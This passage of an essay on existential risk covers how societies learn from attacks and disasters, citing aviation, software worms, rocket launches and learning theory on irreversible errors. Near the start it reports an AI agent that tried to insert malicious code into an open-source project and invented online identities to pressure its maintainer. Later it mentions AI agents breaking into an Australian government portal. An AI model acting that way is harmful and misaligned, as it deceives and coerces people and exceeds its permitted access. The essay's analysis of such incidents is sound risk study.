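However, most of the criteria are only indirect evidence about reversibility. An AI may deceive its operator and cause real harm while the operator can still switch it off. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied the scale to several recent incidents involving AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and placed them at level 2. In the incident IST found most concerning, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented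 online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

IST identified three warning signs in that case, and three signs in a single case is one of the criteria for level 4. Level 2 still seems more sensible, since a person stopped the attempt and the testers found no evidence of harm. But someone applying the written criteria literally could have chosen a different level, so the level alone is a poor guide to whether control is still recoverable.

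*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) measures the severity of harm separately from its persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence covers how difficult the harm is to interrupt. A single scale combines the two, while separate measures let readers distinguish a large failure that engineers can fix in a day from a smaller one that nobody can stop.

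### Separating catastrophe from permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same separation to probabilities. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let Q be the probability that, if C happens, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. The total existential risk is then

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C).

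The formula was developed for AI, but it holds for any cause. It does not supply the probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a large nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 2 percent chance of causing unrecoverable harm. An engineered pandemic has only a 1 percent chance of happening, but a 30 percent chance of causing unrecoverable harm if it does. The war then adds 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2 percent, to existential risk. The pandemic adds 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3 percent, so it is the greater existential risk even though it is a tenth as likely to happen.

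If the war and the pandemic never happen together, the chance of either is 11 percent and the existential risk from both is 0.5 percent. If one occurred, humanity would have about a 95 percent chance of recovering. A treaty that made the war impossible would reduce existential risk to 0.3 percent, but it would also reduce the chance of recovering from a catastrophe to 70 percent, because only the pandemic would remain. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect. Someone who looked only at the chance of recovery would think the treaty had made the world more dangerous.

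The last term in the formula covers permanent losses that happen without a sudden disaster. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer realistically take back control. If the chance of that were 0.4 percent, total existential risk after the treaty would be 0.7 percent, and more than half of it would come from a process with no catastrophe to recover from.

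## How security improves after attacks

A society that survives an attack can find out how it happened and make the next one harder. Aaron Wildavsky thought people become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. He wrote about hazardous technology rather than deliberate attackers, but he still made the strongest general case for learning from harm.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

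On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wildavsky had argued that refusing all risk is the riskiest course. Four days after the accident, he defended that view in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to a science magazine, against the charge that the accident had refuted it. He wrote that scientists make progress by rejecting hypotheses that fail, and voters by removing politicians who fail. His opponents wanted "trial without error", under which people may try something new only if it is guaranteed to do no harm. Nobody can give that guarantee, so the policy amounts to a ban on new things.

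Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He was probably right, but boilers kept exploding for more than a century and killed many people. In 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, American engineers published a national code by 1915, and explosions became much rarer.

His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the letter's argument into a theory that contrasts two strategies. *Carrying the Fire*, an online essay, quotes his definitions: anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. The essay also quotes his complaint that nobody can tell in advance which of many hypothetical dangers will prove real. According to the letter,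 this is because a forecaster can draw on experience or theory, and a ban on trials leaves only theory. Each wrong forecast also uses up money and attention that society will need for the danger that does arrive.

Forbidding trials can therefore make people less safe. A drug may poison a few patients and cure many more, so a regulator who blocks it prevents some deaths and causes others. Wildavsky wanted to judge policies by their net benefit. He also held that richer societies are safer because they have more to spare in an emergency. He compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua a year later, which killed thousands. Wealth explains part of that difference, but the Managua earthquake also struck directly under the city.

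Another of his principles, the "rule of sacrifice", holds that a system stays safe only if its parts take risks. If one bank tries a new payment system and thieves rob it, the other banks can learn from that loss. Short (1990) points out in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that this works only if the parts fail independently. If every bank bought the same software, thieves might rob them all before anyone had learned anything.

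Short also objects that scientists and government monitors discovered many hazards that ordinary use would never have revealed, so some of the safety that Wildavsky credits to experience came from anticipation. According to Short, Wildavsky also assumes that companies' short-term interests lead them to correct their errors, an assumption that research has often failed to confirm. Short's last objection is that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms for society as a whole, which does little for people harmed by somebody else's experiment.

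Wildavsky allowed exceptions. According to Short, he prefers anticipation in the book when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had based an exception on the harm itself. If the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, a society would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". They added that the nightmares people can imagine are potentially limitless, so a society could exhaust itself guarding against them. The 1979 letter proposes guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils.

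These exceptions conflict when an unfamiliar weapon could do unrecoverable harm. Nobody can predict its effects well, so the book's rule favors resilience, while the 1978 essay favors prevention. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, considers anticipation useful for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, want regulators to rely more on resilience for new technologies, but they also think the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. The exceptions do not conflict when harm is bounded and recoverable, so in those cases the strength of Wildavsky's argument depends on how well societies actually learn.

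### The learning cycle

Learning from an attack takes five steps: an attack happens, defenders detect it, they diagnose its cause, they make a repair, and the repair reaches everyone exposed to the same danger. Each step depends on certain conditions, and if any step fails, the next attacker may succeed in the same way.

Security improves after an attack only if survivors can study the attack and later attacks resemble it closely enough for the lessons to apply. Other building owners learn little from a burglary that depended on one careless guard.

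Espionage and slow poisoning are much harder to detect than a bombing. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report in *Averting Catastrophe* that it took about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. Harm is also harder to trace when it has many possible causes, and American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals at the time.

Victims of computer intrusions can also fail to notice them. In June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Australia's prime minister said the company notified his government on September 10 through a general email inbox. The victim therefore lost about three months when it could have been looking for the cause.

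To find the cause of an accident or attack, investigators need access to the evidence and witnesses who will talk, but people who fear blame may withhold both evidence and testimony. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) report in *Variability* that after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, six legal teams at the inquiry each tried to prove that someone else was at fault. American law reduces this problem in transport by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

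Investigators can also blame the wrong cause. Ale and colleagues warn that most data on broken rules come from accidents, while few people count how often someone breaks the same rule and nothing happens. Suppose 80 percent of companies that suffered a break-in had reused old passwords. If 80 percent of the other companies reuse passwords too, these figures don't show that reuse made a break-in more likely.

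A repair must cost less than the harm it prevents and must not create a worse danger. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in a 1987 article on nuclear power that individual safety systems may interfere with one another, so adding more of them can make a plant less safe. Attackers, unlike metal fatigue in a wing, can also adapt to a repair. A thief who finds a new lock on the door may try the window, so a repair against attackers must either block a whole class of attacks or make the alternatives much harder.

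Finally, the repair must reach people who have not yet suffered an attack. They may not know about the repair, or may prefer not to pay for it. This step often takes the longest because it depends on thousands of separate decisions.

### What slow learning costs

A simple bound shows how much a society can lose while it learns. Let C be the most that one attack can cost, and let k be the number of attacks that succeed before the repair is in place. If those attacks cost x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, each is at most C, so

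total loss = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≤ kC.

The bound holds however likely each attack is. k is roughly the number of successful attacks per month times the number of months the repair takes. Suppose each attack can cost up to $10 billion, one succeeds every month, and the repair takes two years. Then k is 24 and the society can lose up to $240 billion. The United States could afford that loss, which is less than 1 percent of its yearly output, but it could ruin Kenya, where it is more than a year and a half of output.

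Halving the repair time would save as much as halving the damage per attack, since either would lower the bound to $120 billion. Partial repairs also help if they come early. If the monthly loss starts at $10 billion and halves every six months as more people install a fix, losses are $60 billion in the first six months, then $30 billion, then $15 billion, and so on. The total never exceeds $120 billion, however long the attacks continue. Starting a partial repair immediately can therefore prevent more losses than waiting two years for a complete one.

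The bound covers only one method of attack. If attackers find a new $10 billion method every time defenders close the old one, the society keeps losing $120 billion a year and its repairs bring no lasting benefit. Twenty methods, each causing losses at this rate and needing its own two-year repair, could cost $4.8 trillion in total.

Losses can also compound. If a hospital system needs six months to recover from each attack, monthly attacks will leave it recovering from six at once, and patients may die whom it could have saved if it were recovering from only one. C must include that extra harm for the bound to hold. An institution, or even a small country, may never recover from a series of attacks that it could have survived individually. Slow learning can therefore make bounded harm intolerable, so a government that waits for attacks still has reason to prepare its investigators and repair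 crews beforehand.

### Air crashes

Aviation has some of the best evidence that the cycle can work. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers didn't know what had caused the crash, so they modified the planes against every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

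British investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage into a water tank and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and they traced the failure to metal fatigue near an opening in the cabin. Manufacturers elsewhere used the findings from the crash investigation in their own designs, so airlines that had never owned a Comet also benefited.

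Flying became much safer over the decades of such investigations. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings on commercial flights worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and about one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Crash investigations account for only part of this improvement, because engines, radar and pilot training also got better for other reasons.

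In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), management researcher Vinit Desai pointed to earlier studies in which older airlines, which had more experience of failure, had fewer accidents. This fits Wildavsky's theory, but dangerous airlines may also have gone out of business before they grew old.

### September 11 and the cockpit door

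Airliners also became harder to use as weapons after September 11, 2001, when 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Until then, airlines had taught crews to cooperate with hijackers. This was sensible when hijackers usually wanted hostages or a flight to another country, but disastrous against hijackers who intended to crash the planes.

Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane hijacked on September 11, 2001, learned by telephone that other hijackers had flown into the World Trade Center. They began to fight back at 9:57, 71 minutes after the first crash. The plane came down in a Pennsylvania field about 20 minutes' flight from Washington. Everyone aboard died, but the hijackers did not reach their target. The passengers changed their response before any agency had time to investigate or issue new rules, because they had heard the news and were able to act on it.

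After the September 11 attacks, resistance to attackers spread quickly among passengers and crew. Passengers and crew overpowered Richard Reid, who tried to light a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and another man with explosives in his underwear in 2009. Airlines needed longer to change their aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration gave them until April 2003, 19 months after the attacks, to install reinforced cockpit doors.

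The repairs varied greatly in cost. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, estimated in 2008 that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year and armed air marshals on some flights about $900 million. They concluded that the doors were worth their cost and the marshals were not. Their conclusion depends on guesses about how many attacks each measure prevents, but the difference in cost is so large that the doors would still be the better value even if those guesses were considerably wrong.

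A hijacker now has to get through a locked cockpit door while passengers expect to die unless they resist. This is a better reason to think security has improved than the fact that no hijacker has flown an airliner into a building since 2001. Such attacks were extremely rare before then too, and the United States also pursued Al-Qaeda abroad, which could also help explain their absence.

Terrorists looked for other ways to attack planes. After Reid's attempt, American screeners made passengers take off their shoes. After British police uncovered a plot in 2006 to use liquid explosives, airports restricted liquids. The cockpit door, reinforced to keep hijackers out, also created a danger. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

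### Worms and patches

Software makers can repair a flaw in days, but the repair protects nobody until users install it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft database software, reached about 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but at least 75,000 machines still lacked it, and nobody could have diagnosed and repaired the flaw in ten minutes.

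In 2002, after the discovery of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, the security researcher Eric Rescorla repeatedly probed a set of vulnerable web servers to see when their administrators fixed it. More than two-thirds of the servers were still vulnerable two weeks after the announcement. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared in September and prompted a second wave of repairs by administrators who had ignored the first warning.

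Attacks also changed how companies make software. After the worms of 2001, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. In 2004 the company turned on the Windows firewall by default, so users were protected without having to turn it on themselves.

Even so, worms continued to appear. In May 2017, WannaCry struck more than 200,000 computers and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had patched the flaw the worm used 59 days earlier. Six weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya used the same flaw and also stole passwords, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network.

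Automatic updates shorten the delay but remove some of the independence that Wildavsky's argument depends on. If everyone installs a repair at the same moment, nobody can learn from someone else's bad experience with it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

### Rocket launches

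Most stories about learning from disaster leave out the organizations that suffered one and learned nothing. Madsen and Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), avoided this problem by comparing the effects of past successes and failures across the whole orbital launch industry. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 (about 9 percent) failed. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organization's record affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

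Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. After one year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If these rates stayed constant, 56 percent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1 percent from a success.

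Two space shuttle flights illustrate the difference. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Three months later, foam struck the wing of Columbia, which broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business.

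Organizations forget even what they learn from failure. The Columbia investigators found that NASA had repeated organizational mistakes that contributed to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. If an organization retained 89 percent of a lesson each year, only about 14 percent would remain after the 17 years between those disasters. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why a repair needs upkeep after the people who remember the disaster have retired.

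The study is good evidence that organizations can learn from failure, but rocket launches are unusually easy to learn from. An explosion is obvious, engineers have measurements from the flight, and the same organization often tries again within months. No opponent studies the repair and plans around it. Some organizations may also have given up after failing, which would make the remaining ones look better at learning.

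### When learning stops

Organizations can also abandon an investigation before learning much from it. In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, to study major computer intrusions much as crash investigators study accidents. According to Gizmodo, its subjects included the Log4Shell flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented that intrusion, and published recommendations for the whole industry.

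In late 2024 the board began to investigate how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. In January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamin Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and prioritize national security.

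The dismissals interrupted the cycle while the board was still diagnosing the attack. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. A former member expected any successors to start the Salt Typhoon review largely from scratch. Other agencies still had staff who could pursue the hackers, but the board had only just begun its own job of explaining the intrusion to everyone who might suffer the next one.

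The board could not compel testimony, and some of its members worked for companies that sold security products. Johnson reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely control investigations of break-ins by their own agents, including the terms on which outside researchers see the evidence. A bill introduced by Senator Ed Markey in September 2026 would create a five-member board for attacks by AI agents that, unlike the earlier board, could subpoena witnesses. It would publish its assessments without assigning legal fault. In November, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

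Markey's board would review AI-led attacks that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. An agent's break-in at an ordinary company might fall outside that mandate, even if the same method would work equally well against a power station.

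## Why trial and error fails when an error is final

Crash investigators and launch engineers could learn from disasters because almost all of humanity survived them. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot learn from existential disasters in this way, so they must handle existential risks differently from every other danger.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues that people's instincts, customs and institutions for dealing with danger grew out of long experience with wild animals, poisonous food, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and wars. Such disasters happened many times, and people adjusted after each one. They could do this because even the worst disasters left humanity's long-term prospects intact. An existential catastrophe would not leave them intact, so there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". The reactive approach, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and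 learn from it, therefore cannot work for existential risks. The alternative is a proactive approach, in which people foresee new kinds of threats and act against them early, even when this is expensive or requires moral sacrifices.

Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from rare impacts by comets or asteroids. He adds that people may not fear such disasters as much as they should because nobody has ever seen one.

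The rejection of the reactive approach goes a little too far. People cannot learn from a final catastrophe once it has run its course, but the reactive approach also includes limiting damage, and it may still be possible to stop a disaster that takes months to unfold. For example, health authorities who contain an engineered germ after it has killed a million people are reacting, and they may prevent extinction.

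The failure of reaction also does not show that foresight will succeed. Wildavsky's complaint that nobody can tell in advance which hypothetical dangers are real applies to final dangers as much as to any others. Bostrom's argument establishes that people would need foresight to be safe from such dangers, but they may not have it.

Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice* that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error". Because they allow no second chances, he argues, humanity needs institutions that prevent such a catastrophe throughout its entire future. This is much harder than preventing one for a single century, because the risk accumulates. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every later century carried the same risk, humanity's chance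 of avoiding one for ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent.

Ord also told Axios that trial and error works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, which may last a couple of election cycles or a few generations. After that, governments lose the will to pay for defenses. This problem also affects recoverable disasters, such as a once-a-century pandemic, which is a reason to expect societies to learn poorly even when they can learn.

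### Three different claims

"No opportunity to learn from errors" can mean that nobody is left to learn, that later success cannot make up for the loss, or that the first error happens before anyone has had a chance to learn. These claims hold under different conditions.

Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the error, but other existential catastrophes might leave billions of people alive. If a tyranny took permanent control of the world, its subjects could understand exactly how it had happened but would have no power to undo it.

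People can learn from a loss that nothing can offset. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterward. The manufacturer can still study the crash and improve its other cars. Aviation became safe this way, as people learned from fatal crashes. An irreparable loss therefore defeats trial and error only when it falls on everyone who could have used the lesson.

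Whether a society can learn before a final disaster depends on the order of events, which may differ from one weapon to another. A new technology might cause several small disasters before a large one, or its first successful use might be the worst. Bostrom's argument relies on this second possibility more than it may seem to, because if smaller disasters always came first and always left time to act, a society could learn from them and never face the final one.

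### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that each attack has a chance p of being final. Humanity gets through one attack with probability 1 − p, and through k attacks with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack has a 1 percent chance of being final, the chance of surviving 50 attacks is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. It falls to 37 percent after 100 attacks and to less than 1 percent after 500. A repair can limit the total loss when the harm from each attack is bounded, but it doesn't help after a final attack.

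The formula assumes that p never changes and that the attacks are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be true, so it is useful to see what happens without them.

If the chance that an attack is final differs from one attack to the next, the chance of surviving k attacks is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). The same product appears in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning programs that nobody resets after a mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the product does not require independence, as long as each p is the chance that an attack is final given that no earlier one was.

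Defenders who survive an attack may learn enough to make the next one less dangerous. If p, the chance of not surviving an attack, starts at 1 percent and halves after every attack, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. If p instead falls from 1/100 for the first attack to 1/101 for the second, 1/102 for the third and so on, the chance of surviving k attacks is 99/(99 + k). That is 66 percent after 50 attacks and 9 percent after 1,000, and it keeps falling toward zero. *REVERSAL-BENCH* describes eventual ruin as inevitable whenever an agent cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. That is true if the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, but not if it shrinks fast enough.

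Attackers also learn, which can raise the probability p that an attack succeeds. If p starts at 1 percent and doubles after every ten attacks, the chance of surviving 50 attacks is about 4 percent.

Dependence between attacks can raise the chance of surviving many of them. Bostrom considers the first atomic bomb test the first existential risk humans created, because some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. The risk was real only in the sense that people could not yet rule it out, and it did not build up with further tests, since the true chance was zero every time. Suppose that p for some new weapon is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, and is the same in every attack. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of surviving 50 attacks is (1 + 0.98⁵⁰)/2, or 68 percent, compared with about 60 percent if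 each attack carried an independent 1 percent risk.

### Regret, and why most learners can try everything

Computer scientists study a similar problem in agents, which are programs that choose actions, see the results and adjust. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the reward it missed by not choosing as well as possible. Over T rounds,

regret = the sum, over all rounds, of (best available reward − reward received).

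An agent is usually said to learn successfully if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Its total regret may keep rising, as long as it rises more slowly than T.

A commuter who can take either of two roads to work scores each trip between 0 and 1. If she spends ten days testing the worse road, she loses at most 10 points, which over 10,000 trips is a thousandth of a point per trip. Liaw and Plaut explain that bounded losses make exploring freely safe, because each try loses at most a fixed amount and a long future makes up for it.

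The commuter also starts each day at home, whatever happened the day before. When an action can permanently change the agent's situation, theorists usually assume either that someone resets the agent from time to time or that it can get from any situation back to any other. Nearly all of learning theory relies on some assumption of this sort, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025).

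The "Heaven or Hell" puzzle shows why trial and error fails when an error is final. An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. If high reward is 1 per round and low reward is 0, an agent that chooses wrongly has a regret of T − 1 over T rounds. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of (T − 1)/2, so its expected regret per round stays near one half however many rounds it plays. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent can only learn where an action leads by taking it.

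Learning fails in this puzzle because the agent cannot offset the loss and makes its first error before it has had any lesson. These two conditions are enough even when the agent survives, since the agent in Hell is alive and knows exactly what it did wrong.

### Agents that must try everything

One response is to use a weaker standard, which theorists call asymptotic optimality. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, not as well as an agent that chose correctly from the beginning. An agent in Hell passes this test, since every action there is equally bad.

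Even that standard is too demanding in a dangerous world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to meet it in every computable world will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself even if it tries, which in the real world would take a severe loss of ability.

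The proof has two steps. First, suppose the agent tries a course of action several times and then gives it up for good. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, one more try would bring the highest reward forever. An agent that must do well in every possible world therefore has to keep trying every course of action. Second, suppose one of those courses of action has at least a small chance ε of destroying the agent each time. By the survival formula, the agent's chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero because n grows without limit.

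The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that received them could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues found that the existing algorithms that meet the standard try everything even without this assumption.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know and might be missing something wonderful. The theorem is about agents that cannot leave this kind of doubt unresolved.

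A less demanding agent can stop testing. Cohen and colleagues describe one that weighs possible worlds by their probability and chooses between a safe action that yields a reward of 0.5 per round and an untested one that may yield 1 per round from some unknown round onward, or never. At the start, trying the untested action once has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever yield a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value below 0.5, so the agent stops. It may be wrong to stop, but accepting that possibility lets it avoid endless risk.

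This limits what the theorem implies about curiosity in general. If a fatal technology is within reach, a society that insisted on finding out what every possible technology does would eventually try it, but societies don't have to do this if they are willing to leave some questions open.

### When one careless trial is too many

Most real choices are less stark than Heaven or Hell, because new situations resemble old ones to some degree. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can use this resemblance to decide when to act. In each round, it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to its usual policy. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be any size. Committing has a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and that reward changes by at most a fixed amount L for each unit of unfamiliarity, so the worst possible reward falls gradually as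 situations become less familiar.

An agent that always commits in the first round, whatever it sees, can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the unfamiliarity of the situation, and unfamiliarity is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average unfamiliarity, so the average loss from a single commitment is infinite, and nothing the agent does in later rounds can offset it.

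Real weapons can do only finite harm, so this result does not apply to them literally, but an error may still do more harm than the agent can make up for in the time it has. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a run of fixed length, and that the agent could make up for any of them in a long enough run. A species cannot recover from extinction however much time passes, so a trap with no exit, like Hell, is a better model of an existential catastrophe.

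Caution can also fail. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 situations, all of them 1,000 units from anything familiar, and that L is 1. Committing might gain 1 point every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that never commits misses 1,000 points if committing was safe, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 points if it was not. If the two possibilities are equally likely, every strategy has an expected regret of at least about 500, or half a point per round. A longer run does not lower the regret per round, because in this construction the situations become less familiar as the run gets longer.

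Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent in this position should always abstain. Abstaining is safe, but the agent gives up everything it could have gained if committing was harmless. Defenders and critics of precaution are both right about such a case, since the danger is real and avoiding it means forgoing those possible gains.

They give an algorithm that works between these extremes. The agent marks out a trusted region around what it knows and abstains outside it. Inside, it sorts similar situations into small groups and keeps committing in each group until the evidence shows that doing so causes harm. It will make mistakes, but only recoverable ones. Its average regret approaches zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed source.

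Learning becomes very slow when many features matter. If n numbers describe a situation, halving the average regret takes about 2ⁿ⁺² times as many rounds, ignoring smaller factors. That is 8 times as many when n is 1 and about 4,000 times as many when n is 10.

### Asking someone who knows

The agent in Heaven or Hell would choose correctly if it could ask someone who knew where each action led. Several research groups have therefore studied agents with a mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that chooses the action when asked.

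Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider an agent whose reward in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these rewards is its chance of surviving every round. The usual goal of a low average risk is not enough here, because an agent with an average risk of 1 percent per round is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe within 10,000 rounds. Its total risk has to approach zero, or at least the total risk that the mentor it can ask for help would have run.

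Even with a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe, an agent in the worst case must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause one. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small sections and setting the safe action in each one independently, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections, and the risks from its wrong guesses add up.

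The agent can do better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern simple enough to learn. It can then imitate the mentor in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. As the run gets longer, its extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with traps. They prove that, without any resets, such an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while needing the mentor less and less.

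Letting the agent ask a mentor questions makes learning possible again, but only under strict conditions. An action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent must recognize perfectly when a situation is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. When many features matter, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

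In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent itself more cautious. It ranks its theories of the world by probability, keeps enough of the most probable ones to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and picks the action with the best worst-case result across those theories. It lets a mentor choose instead when the mentor seems likely to do better. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody needs to list the dangerous events in advance, which answers part of Wildavsky's complaint about foresight. In its general form, though, the method requires more computation than any machine could perform.

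### From an agent to a society

These theorems are about an agent that chooses its own actions. In security, an attacker also makes choices, including whether to attack, while a government decides how much others will be able to do. It may let companies sell synthetic DNA without checking the buyers, or let a laboratory publish the recipe for a dangerous germ. These permissions correspond to the agent's actions in the theorems. They can be irreversible even before anyone is harmed, because a government cannot make people forget a published recipe.

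*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes how a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be dangerous. The firm cannot scale back down. People learn about the danger both by using the technology and by waiting.

An invented example shows how irreversibility can make it better to wait. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 a year in good and a 10 percent chance of doing 50 a year in harm, and that everyone will know which is true after one year, whether or not anyone uses it. Using it immediately is worth 9 − 5 = 4 a year on average. If nobody can withdraw it, two years of use are worth 8. Waiting a year and then using it only if it is safe is worth 9, so waiting is better. If a government could withdraw it after a bad first year, immediate use would be worth 4 + 9 = 13 over the two years, which is better than waiting.

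Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a firm that knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. If the firm scales up more slowly than the cap allows because bad news may still arrive, society benefits from that caution too. Of the formal results, this one is closest to a real policy choice. But in their model, whether the technology is dangerous is a fact of nature, and nobody is looking for ways to make it dangerous.

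The theorems give weaker guarantees against an attacker. Liaw and Plaut assume that situations arrive at random from a fixed source, while an attacker looks for the situation that the defender understands least. Both papers on mentors allow for an opponent to some extent. In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 model, an adversary can pick each new situation after seeing everything the agent has done, but it cannot disguise an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one. A real attacker would try to do that, for example by ordering pieces of a dangerous gene from several suppliers so that each order looks routine.

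Attackers can often use trial and error. A group whose homemade germ fails to spread has lost some money and time, but it can try again. Because the group can recover from its errors, the favorable results about free exploration apply to it, even though they don't apply to everyone else, for whom an error can be final.

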